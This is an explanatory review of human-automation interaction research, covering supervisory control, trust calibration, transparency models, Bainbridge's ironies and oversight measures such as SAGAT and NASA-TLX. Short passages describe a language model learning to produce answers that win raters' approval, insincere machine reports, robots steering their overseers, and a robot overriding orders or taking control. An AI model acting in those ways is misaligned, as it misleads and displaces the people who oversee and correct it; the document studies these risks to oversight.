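# Bidirectional Human-Automation Interaction Research and Its Coverage of AI Oversight

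## What bidirectional human-automation interaction means

In bidirectional human-automation interaction, information, correction or adaptation passes both from a machine to a person and from the person to the machine. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, built a simple case of it. A simulated robot searched the back of a building while a participant in the role of a soldier watched the nearby road. When somebody walked into the area, the robot displayed a question about whether it had correctly classified the passer-by as dangerous or harmless, and as walking through or trying to get into the building. The participant could confirm the classification, or answer no and choose from three other descriptions. The participants were students and other local people in Florida.

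The case belongs to human factors, also called ergonomics, which studies how people perform with machines and work systems and how to design these to suit people. In this literature, automation means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do, such as sorting passers-by. For decades, most research on automation concerned people who watched a machine and took over when it failed. Interest in machines that also accept correction came later and grew out of an older idea called supervisory control.

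### Supervisory control and levels of automation

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. An early and influential account, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed what engineers then knew about remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their arms and sensors. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that could handle varied jobs there alone. The practical course was to give a computer short stretches of the work and leave planning and judgement to the operator.

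One example is a system that was under development in the same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved the mechanical arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. The program then checked the force on the arm. Strong resistance meant that the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The program ended once the resistance was weak enough to show that the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* divides such a supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

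Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant it to counter the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. In the version later writers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 only when the program selects something to report. At level 10 it decides and acts without the person. Critics complained that the scale did not help designers choose a level, but Sheridan and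 Verplank had never intended it for that purpose.

A more important gap here is that no level of the scale describes a person telling the computer that its assessment of the situation is wrong. The scale describes in some detail what the computer tells the person, but it limits the person's side of the exchange to choosing, approving, vetoing or asking for a report.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, integrating it, deciding and acting. A designer can set the level of automation for each one separately. The robot in the opening case gathered information about passers-by and integrated it into a classification by itself, but left its human partner to judge that classification. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), a history of the field by people who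 took part in it, Wickens combines the two scales into a single "degree of automation". The degree rises when the machine gets more authority or takes on later functions, such as deciding and acting, as well as earlier ones.

In all of this, a designer still fixes the division of labour in advance. In the years after the Second World War, human factors researchers listed what people do better and what machines do better, and assigned tasks accordingly. From the 1980s, some argued for adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work as the demands on the person change. This requires the machine to have information about its operator. Wilson explains in the same history that a pilot in a highly automated cockpit mostly sits and watches, so the machine has very little behaviour to observe. Researchers therefore trained classifiers to estimate from brain, heart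 and eye signals when an operator needed help. The operator of such a system informs the machine without meaning to. Deliberate correction, of the kind the robot asked for, is a further step. Wright and colleagues describe their group's earlier experiments as one-way, because the machine reported its perceptions, goals and actions but the participants could not respond.

### Three things called "bidirectional"

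Researchers use "bidirectional" to mean two-way communication, two-way transparency or mutual adaptation. A system can have one of these without the others, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In two-way communication, each side can send the other messages and act on those it receives. Wright and colleagues distinguish it from one-way communication by whether teammates can question one another, update goals and correct misinformation. They point out that the interface determines this, so a design decision made long before the team starts work may affect what people think of the machine. They expected two-way communication to be more accurate, because recipients can ask for missing information, and more timely, because nobody has to wonder whether a message is out of date. Experiments have to establish whether these gains occur.

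For a long time, getting the machine to understand the human's reply was the harder half of two-way communication. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, give the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down. A human helper would look for a table, but a machine that processes only the words might let go of the glass or set it on the floor. They judged that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa lacked the world knowledge needed for real collaboration. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, which is one reason research on robots and cockpits is now relevant to chatbots and software agents.

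Transparency is how far one party can see what the other is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, call it bidirectional when both the people and the machines can get the information they need about the team and the shared task, understand it and project what follows from it. The screen in the robot study had a panel for each direction. One showed the robot's current goal, its priority and its projected loss. The other showed the robot's estimate of the human's goal, priority and potential loss, so that a participant could spot a misreading before it did any damage. Holder and colleagues say far fewer studies have examined the flow of information from users to the machine than from the machine to users.

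Communication and transparency work together in an example from Barnes and colleagues. A planning program has chosen a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can see the plan and the reasons for it. The operator may give timeliness more weight and look at the revised plan, or propose sending a drone and let the program work out the consequences. Although information flows both ways, the human has authority as what Barnes and colleagues call "the senior partner", with the power to change either the program's priorities or its plan.

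Mutual adaptation goes further, because both parties change how they behave. A robot that accepts a correction about one passer-by but classifies the next one exactly as before has communicated without adapting. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) compared three robot behaviours in an experiment where people and a robot controlled a movement together. In one session the robot always moved towards the best goal, whatever the user did. In another it estimated which goal the user preferred and helped them reach it, even if a better one was available. In the mutual-adaptation session the robot also took account of how willing the user was to change strategy. The researchers expected the inflexible robot to get the best results, the compliant one to earn the most trust, and the mutually adapting one to come out in between on both counts.

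*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes how a robot and its user can adapt to each other. The robot starts without knowing the user's "adaptability", meaning their willingness to adopt a strategy that the robot demonstrates. It infers this from the user's actions and adjusts its own. In experiments on jointly moving objects, passing one another in a shared space, and shared control, teams did significantly better with mutual adaptation than when only the robot adapted, and trust ratings were about the same. Part of the gain came from users who gave up their first choice and followed the robot. This is good when the robot knows the better goal, but it is also a concern for oversight, because the robot is influencing the person who is supposed to correct it.

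Researchers have applied the idea outside the laboratory. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of this literature, includes work on rehabilitation robots, navigation and a robotic dish at a dining table.

### Aviation and military laboratories

The field took its problems from the organisations that paid for it. Many of the early ones came from aviation, such as how a pilot's corrections can make an aircraft oscillate and how flight-deck automation can itself cause accidents. The US Navy was an early sponsor. The Office of Naval Research funded Sheridan's work on supervisory control, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on an undersea manipulator. In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Parasuraman recalls that adaptive automation remained largely theoretical until the Navy funded experiments under a programme on dividing tasks between pilots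 and "intelligent cockpits".

Research on people and machines as teammates has relied heavily on the US Army and Air Force. Wright and colleagues and Barnes and colleagues published their reports through the Army Research Laboratory, and staff of both services' laboratories co-wrote the paper on two-way transparency. In 2009 the Army began a ten-year robotics programme with universities and industry. According to the Army's *Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips*, the programme moved government and industry towards treating robots as teammates rather than only as tools. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of the subject for the Air Force Research Laboratory, concentrates on military operations but describes many of its research aims as relevant to civilian work too.

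These sponsors wanted help with urgent decisions. According to the National Academies, the military hopes AI in command and control will provide faster processing of many kinds of data, automatic mission planning and quicker predictions for targeting. Barnes and colleagues describe software that takes the initiative when its operator is overloaded and returns it when the workload drops. In their most extreme example, a system shoots down an incoming missile on its own once the deadline for a human decision has passed. The experiments also involved time pressure. In the robot study, a passer-by crossed the scene in about ten seconds, and the experimenters always knew whether that person was dangerous.

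### The field's working vocabulary

A few terms recur in nearly every study. Situation awareness, in Mica Endsley's widely used account, is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. For example, someone on watch may see a man by the wall, realise that he is waiting for a gap in the traffic, and expect him at the door in a few seconds. Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to the effort a person has available, so the same task can be a higher workload for one person than for another.

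Trust is the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output. Trust and reliance often don't match, since someone who distrusts a system may still follow it for lack of time. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for how closely a person's trust in a machine matches its reliability. Wright and colleagues repeat the field's usual warning that too much trust leads to complacency or misuse, while too little leads people to leave a useful system unused.

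Complacency is too little monitoring of a machine that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the machine did not flag, without adequate checking. In the opening case, a participant would show automation bias by pressing "accurate" at every question without looking at the road, or by overlooking an attacker because the robot had raised no question. The terms overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them. Wickens, for example, describes complacency as overreliance.

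### Judging a language model in training and in use

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it fluency and knowledge but does not make it a dependable assistant. They then train it on human feedback. In the classic procedure, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They also use other AI models as judges, and automatic checks where a task has a verifiable result.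 Much of this training is for alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. The match is imperfect because the model learns to produce what the judges approved, and people sometimes approve an answer that they would reject on a closer look.

Someone who rates answers in training and someone who supervises a system in use both have to notice when a machine is wrong, but their mistakes have different consequences. The supervisor deals with one system in one situation and can usually stop or override it. If the supervisor misses an error, the harm happens in that situation, and the machine normally works the same way afterwards. The rater's judgements are used to change the model rather than to stop it, so a habit that many raters share, such as preferring the more confident of two answers, can become a habit of the model in every later conversation.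 Holder and colleagues observe that human supervision and feedback before release strongly affect how well an advanced system performs, and that its users seldom see this work. Raters may have minutes to decide, while the robot's partner had seconds, but they often lack a known right answer to check against, which the robot study had. Someone judging a long computer program or a piece of original research may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

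## Theories of how people and machines inform each other

A person supervising a machine has to notice when it is wrong and know what to do about it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both harder. Her paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, but later work on supervising machines often cites it. The theories that followed try to solve these problems by matching people's trust to the machine's reliability, showing them its reasoning, and eventually letting them respond to the machine.

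### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge began with designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Designers also leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have thought little about how to support the person doing them. The operator usually has to monitor the automation and, if it isn't working, take over or call someone more experienced.

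Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong. The usual actions may not work, and a clumsy operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Bainbridge concluded that the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

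Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone who has to act quickly in an emergency has no time to do so.

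Monitoring has its own difficulties. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

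Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and more precisely, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for what is acceptable.

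She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the plant could shut itself down. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that no one has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

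Supervision should therefore get worse as a machine gets more reliable, unless somebody pays for supervisors to practice. Bainbridge assembled this argument from separate findings and did not test it as a whole, and some parts apply more widely than others. The half-hour limit comes from tasks with rare signals and little else to do, so it may not hold for someone who spends the day reading and editing a machine's output. Loss of skill and the difficulty of checking a better decision-maker do not depend on boredom. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, extends her points to generative AI but concedes that very little is known about how handing over parts of a job will affect people's cognitive skills.

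Another objection, from *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the field of human factors itself tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of its solutions would work without that variation. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in plants, which rely on operators to fill the gaps because written procedures cannot cover every event. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

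The machine in her account is a controller that follows rules. It can break, and it can mask a fault by compensating for it, but it has no aims of its own.

### Trust that matches the machine

An operator who cannot check everything still has to decide when to step in. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides this decision when a machine is too complex to understand completely. In their account, information about the machine shapes a person's beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence and workload also affect reliance.

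Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, leads to misuse, and distrust, where trust falls short of capability, leads to disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

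An operator's trust can match a machine's average reliability and still be wrong in each situation. Suppose a detector is correct 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and half the days are foggy. Its average is 75%, so an operator who always trusts it at 75% trusts it too much in fog and too little in clear weather. Lee and See call how much trust changes when capability changes "resolution", and this operator's trust has none. They add "specificity", which is high when a person's trust applies to a particular function or moment and low when it applies to the whole machine over the long run.

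Three kinds of information can support trust. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Between people, purpose includes loyalty, goodwill and whether the other person has a motive to lie. Trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their record. Lee and See saw a fundamental difficulty in applying this to machines, because automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies those of its designers. An operator can therefore judge its purpose by learning what the designers meant it to do and whether the current job fits that intent.

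Lee and See argue that trust is ultimately a feeling rather than a calculation, though analysis, rules of thumb and reputation all influence it. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. A trusting disposition does not necessarily lead to misuse. In another experiment, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

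This theory also holds that trust between people is mutual in a way that trust in a machine is not, because a machine has no awareness of, or concern about, whether anyone trusts it. Participants in one study ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to another operator, although the same automatic controller did the work in every case. Those participants were more likely to delegate if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. Participants who knew they were handing control to a machine showed no such effect.

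The National Academies accept much of the account but doubt that calibration is sufficient for good results, and cite conflicting evidence. One explanation is that calibration helps only if the person and the machine make different mistakes, because knowing when to doubt the machine is no use if the person would get the same cases wrong. Relying on a machine that is worse than the person at a task can also be sensible if it frees the person for something more important. Calibration is therefore a reasonable target for one person and one task, but a weaker guide to how well the whole arrangement works.

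### Showing what, why and what next

To match their trust to a machine's capability, people need information about the machine. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) sets out what a machine should display for this purpose. Its SAT model, which Chen and others first published in 2014, concerns "agents", meaning robots or programs that pursue goals with some independence. The model's three levels follow the three parts of situation awareness in Endsley's account.

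Level 1 of the SAT model covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals, intentions and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it takes into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are. In Endsley's account, each stage builds on the one before, but the SAT levels are independent, so a designer can display either an agent's reasoning or its forecast without the other.

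The theory predicts that operators who see all three levels will understand the agent better, foresee its actions, and more often accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. It also predicts that an agent that reports its uncertainty may gain trust even if it is fairly unreliable, because people learn that it can detect its own limits. Experiments have given this mixed support. Chen (2021) warned in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* that forecasts may also lead people to overtrust an unreliable agent.

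Displaying an agent's reasoning is of limited use if the operator cannot reply. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent that reports that it planned under constraints *x*, *y* and *z*. The operator knows, perhaps from an intelligence report the agent does not have, that *z* no longer matters. The operator can see from the display that the plan is worse than it needs to be, but the plan improves only if the operator can tell the agent to ignore *z*.

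The 2018 version, called the Dynamic SAT model, adds this reply. It first describes how the levels affect one another inside the agent. Chen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree changes which obstacles and routes are relevant. It also changes the forecast, which now includes reaching the tree but not the sign. An obstruction on the way changes the forecast again. Results also affect later plans. After meeting the obstruction once, the vehicle picks a route to the sign that avoids it. If it gets stuck in a mud puddle on the way, the mismatch between forecast and result gives it the new goal of getting out.

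The surroundings and the human teammate both affect this cycle, but the teammate has what Chen and colleagues call a "privileged loop" into it, and can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast at any time. The agent needs to understand the person's intentions, constraints and overall objective to plan well. It must therefore be able to learn from human input, or at least understand it, which the original model did not require. Chen and colleagues also hoped that two-way communication would prevent information overload, since people could specify what they needed. In 2018 this was a proposal. They had tested what the agent shows the person, but said that the benefit of similar information from the person remained to be seen.

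### What a robot shows about itself and about its partner

A person who corrects a robot also needs to know whether it understood the correction. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, distinguishes "robot-to-human" transparency, in which a robot shows facts about itself and its work, from "robot-of-human" transparency, in which it shows what it has understood about the person. In both cases the robot informs the human, though the names can be misread as opposite directions of communication. The robot that asked about passers-by had one panel of each kind.

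Lyons sorts what a robot shows about itself into four categories: its purpose, its current task, its method of analysis and its surroundings. An operator who knows that a search-and-rescue robot is checking a victim for signs of life will understand why it is hovering over one spot. Without that knowledge, the operator might think it is flying home and has broken down. An operator who also knows that the robot's sensors work poorly in mountains may choose to send a search party on foot instead. And an operator who knows that the robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can take over navigation after learning that someone has compromised the ground sensors.

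The information a robot shows about the person covers the division of labour and the person's state, such as overload, frustration or fatigue. As in adaptive automation, the robot may have to sense this state. Lyons suggests that it might then offer to do more of the work or, if a tired operator becomes a safety risk, take control. Taking control fits awkwardly with a privileged loop for the human, because the robot would be deciding when the human is no longer fit to use that loop. Lyons includes the possibility of a robot overriding an order, and wants users to know beforehand that this could happen, when and why. He would use training to teach users about the robot's purpose and methods, and the display to show whatever changes during the job.

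### What a machine needs to be a team player

People and machines need more than good displays to work as a team. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argues that designers must build in, from the beginning, ways for people to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently when they see a need. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) expands these two properties into four requirements based on how people coordinate with each other.

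The parties must have a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, keep repairing misunderstandings and say if they are dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to signal that they are departing from the usual compact of the road. The parties must also be able to predict one another's actions and direct one another as conditions change. Finally, they need common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure he had noticed it, because the technology did not show who had seen what.

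They derived ten challenges for designers from these requirements. An agent must enter the compact, model what its partners are doing, be predictable, accept direction, make its status and intentions obvious, interpret people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help direct attention, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

Some of these conflict with each other. An agent that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. This is a problem for the mutual adaptation that some robotics researchers want. Managing attention is equally difficult. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without the crew knowing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew takes over unprepared. Bainbridge described the same problem of automation hiding a fault. The usual remedy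 is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to sound too early and too often, or too late.

Klein and colleagues did not think that any automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into the compacts people make. They expected that agents might, at best, one day join a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking words literally and missing nuance. Language models have largely overcome that weakness, but the compact also requires a commitment to the joint goal, which understanding what a partner means does not provide.

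### A worked example

Suppose a flying robot is searching for a missing hiker. It has 40 minutes of battery left and two places to search, a rocky slope and a ravine. The table applies the three SAT levels to this example in both directions, from robot to person and from person to robot.

| Level | Robot to operator | Operator to robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is happening | Hovering over the slope to check for signs of life. The ravine is next, then home. | The goal is still to find the hiker. A ground team is on its way to the slope. |
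| 2. Why | The heat camera found a warm spot on the slope. Battery life is the only time limit in the plan. | A witness saw the hiker walking towards the ravine. The ground team can search the slope. |
| 3. What to expect, and how surely | Slope done in 12 minutes, ravine in 32, landing in 38. Warm rocks could hide a person: about a 3 in 10 chance of missing someone on the slope. | A storm will make flying impossible in about 30 minutes, give or take five. The witness was fairly sure, but some distance away. |

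The plan is sound based on the robot's information, because the robot would land with two minutes of battery left. But the operator has a forecast that a storm will arrive before the landing. Neither can detect the problem alone, because the robot doesn't have the forecast and the operator doesn't have the landing time.

Once the operator has entered the right-hand column, the robot drops the slope and recalculates. Reaching and searching the ravine takes 20 minutes and the flight home takes six, so it would land after 26 minutes. That is before the storm is expected, but too late if the storm comes five minutes early. If the robot reports this, the operator can order it to leave the ravine two minutes sooner and land after 24. The uncertainty at level 3 changes the decision, whereas a forecast of "30 minutes" alone would not have.

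Level 2 also matters when information goes from the operator to the robot. If the operator had only ordered the robot to the ravine, the robot would have no basis for reconsidering the slope if the ground team got lost. The robot should also display what it has understood, as Lyons recommends. If its screen lists the slope as "searched" when it should say "left to the ground team", the operator can catch the error before everyone assumes the slope has been searched.

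### What the theories take for granted

The example works because the robot and the operator both want to find the hiker. Lyons and Havig state the general assumption that the best teamwork between humans and machines requires shared intent as well as shared awareness. Klein and colleagues allow for negotiation over goals, but within a compact that already commits everyone to some alignment. The National Academies say that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal, and they think this assumption deserves examination. They are mainly concerned with fast-changing military operations, where units' goals can conflict as new information arrives. A system acting on more information than its human partner has may then seem untrustworthy even though it performs well.

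The example also assumes sincere reports, since the robot's stated reason for hovering is useful only if the warm spot really is the reason. These theories account for honest error, which displays of uncertainty and calibration are meant to address. They are much less useful against a report that a machine produces because it will win approval. Lee and See found the motive to lie discussed in research on trust between people, but the machines they considered had no motives. Their nearest warning is that people may attribute intentions to a machine that talks.

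Lastly, the operator has to be able to judge what the robot reports. This is easy when it means comparing a landing time with a storm forecast. But when a decision depends on more factors than a person can follow, the display must leave most of them out, and the operator cannot tell whether the omitted ones mattered. Unlike the other theorists, Bainbridge doubted from the start that people could do this checking. She wrote that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even when that is not the most efficient way to do the job.

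## How human oversight is measured

Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of a machine by people who can step in to reduce harm. Theories of oversight refer to awareness, effort and trust, which researchers cannot observe directly, so they combine several instruments. In the robot study, Wright and colleagues gave participants a workload questionnaire, a trust survey and questions about the situation, tracked their eyes with cameras, and timed their answers. Such instruments often disagree, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

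### Pausing the simulation to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what a person knows during a task. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning and blanks the screens. The participant answers questions for a minute or two, guessing if unsure, and then the simulation resumes. A fighter pilot might have to give the position of each enemy aircraft, say which is the greatest threat, and predict where it will be a minute later.

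Before the experiment, researchers analyse the job and list everything the operator needs to know. At each pause, participants answer questions drawn at random from this list. If they could guess the questions, they would watch those items and neglect others, which would look like better awareness. The pauses also come at random times, though Endsley recommends none in the first three to five minutes, while participants are still learning what is happening.

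The researchers score each answer by comparing it with the simulator's record of that moment. They allow a margin of error, such as 10 miles per hour either side of the true ground speed, and count skipped questions as wrong. The simulator doesn't record what a situation means or what will happen next, so an expert who has seen all the information supplies the correct answers to questions about these.

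The pauses could change the behaviour under study. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, they knew there would be no pause. In the rest, they knew one might come, and it came in half of those missions. Neither the pauses nor the possibility of one significantly changed how many aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down. With only six pilots, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

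*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. In 152 studies where researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5%. The figure rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used the technique as intended. Both figures come from an analysis by Endsley and rest on the assumption that the researchers were right to expect a difference. There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. It also suits simulators better than real work because it requires pausing the task, which isn't possible in settings such as an operating theatre.

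SAGAT tests what people hold in memory, so someone who has forgotten a reading but knows where to find it gets no credit. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this by leaving the screens on and timing the answers. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences and that it harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such harm found any.

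Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, but people cannot report what they failed to notice. In most studies, scores on the best-known self-rating scale do not correlate significantly with SAGAT scores. These self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness more highly. Among 238 American F-15 pilots, supervisors' ratings of a pilot's awareness correlated at 0.91 with colleagues' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, but at only 0.45 with the pilot's own.

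### Rating workload

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on 16 experiments in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. The final version of the questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and the person's own performance. After a task, the participant marks a position on a line for each scale, and each mark is scored from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a high number means the participant thinks they did badly.

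The participant then sees all 15 pairs of the six scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from zero to five, is its weight. According to NASA's manual, the overall score is the sum of each scale's rating times its weight, divided by 15. The table shows an invented result for someone who spent an hour checking a machine's decisions.

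| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 1,000 / 15, or about 67. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 52, because it counts the irrelevant physical scale as much as the others. Many researchers use the plain average anyway. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that they sometimes justify this by the time it saves, and that the two scores correlate highly in some studies. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, of which 29 compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded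 that researchers could seemingly use either method.

Hart also listed problems with ratings in general. A task feels easier after a hard one, and people stretch or shrink their use of the scale to fit the tasks in the experiment. Nobody has established a "redline", a score above which workload is too high, so the 67 in the table does not show whether the checker is overloaded. The score is useful mainly for comparison, for instance with the same person's score on a different display. The separate ratings can be more informative than the total, because a designer would address time pressure differently from frustration.

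Workload scores can also vary independently of performance. Someone may do a hard task well but be exhausted by it, and Hart cites evidence that people find watching for rare events demanding even though it looks easy. Matthews (2019) suggests that these ratings may describe how operators perceive themselves and be only loosely related to how they process the task. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed human-computer interaction research and found severe problems in how researchers apply the measure.

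### The trust scale of Jian and colleagues

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues derived the questionnaire from groups of words that people associated with trust. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12.

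A single score treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which may be wrong. A participant who finds a system dependable but is also wary of it might answer 6 to every statement and score 4.3, almost the same as the 4.0 scored by someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout. The National Academies point to evidence that distrust is a related but separate attitude and suggest measuring it separately. They add that when a highly reliable machine fails, trust scores tend to split into a high group and a low group, and that participants' general tendency to trust does not explain the split well. An average across all participants would then describe very few of them.

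The scale's basis is also uncertain. Expert reviewers for an online database of human-robot interaction scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the finished questionnaire consists of statements. The original work did not explain how the words became statements or report any test of whether the scale measures trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original version skews towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, although a comparison between two systems may still be valid if the skew affects both equally.

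Researchers often apply such trust questionnaires to AI without checking that they work there. von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues tested this one in an experiment in which 1,485 people observed interactions with AI systems, some of them designed to be trustworthy. This kind of test can show whether scores distinguish trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones, but not whether people who report more trust rely on a system more, because observers have no decision to make.

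### Eye movements and response times

An eye tracker uses cameras to record where a person looks, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Researchers mark areas of interest on the screen, such as a fuel gauge, and count how often the eyes settle there. The tracker records throughout the task without interrupting it. Researchers can use the recording to tell whether someone approved a machine's decision without looking at the evidence.

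Eye tracking cannot show whether people understood what they looked at. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes it as a measure of perception only, and even that link is inconsistent. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. Pupils also respond to workload, emotion and the brightness of the room. Wright and colleagues used eye tracking as an objective measure of workload, while other researchers use it to measure situation awareness, so a change in eye movements can have more than one explanation.

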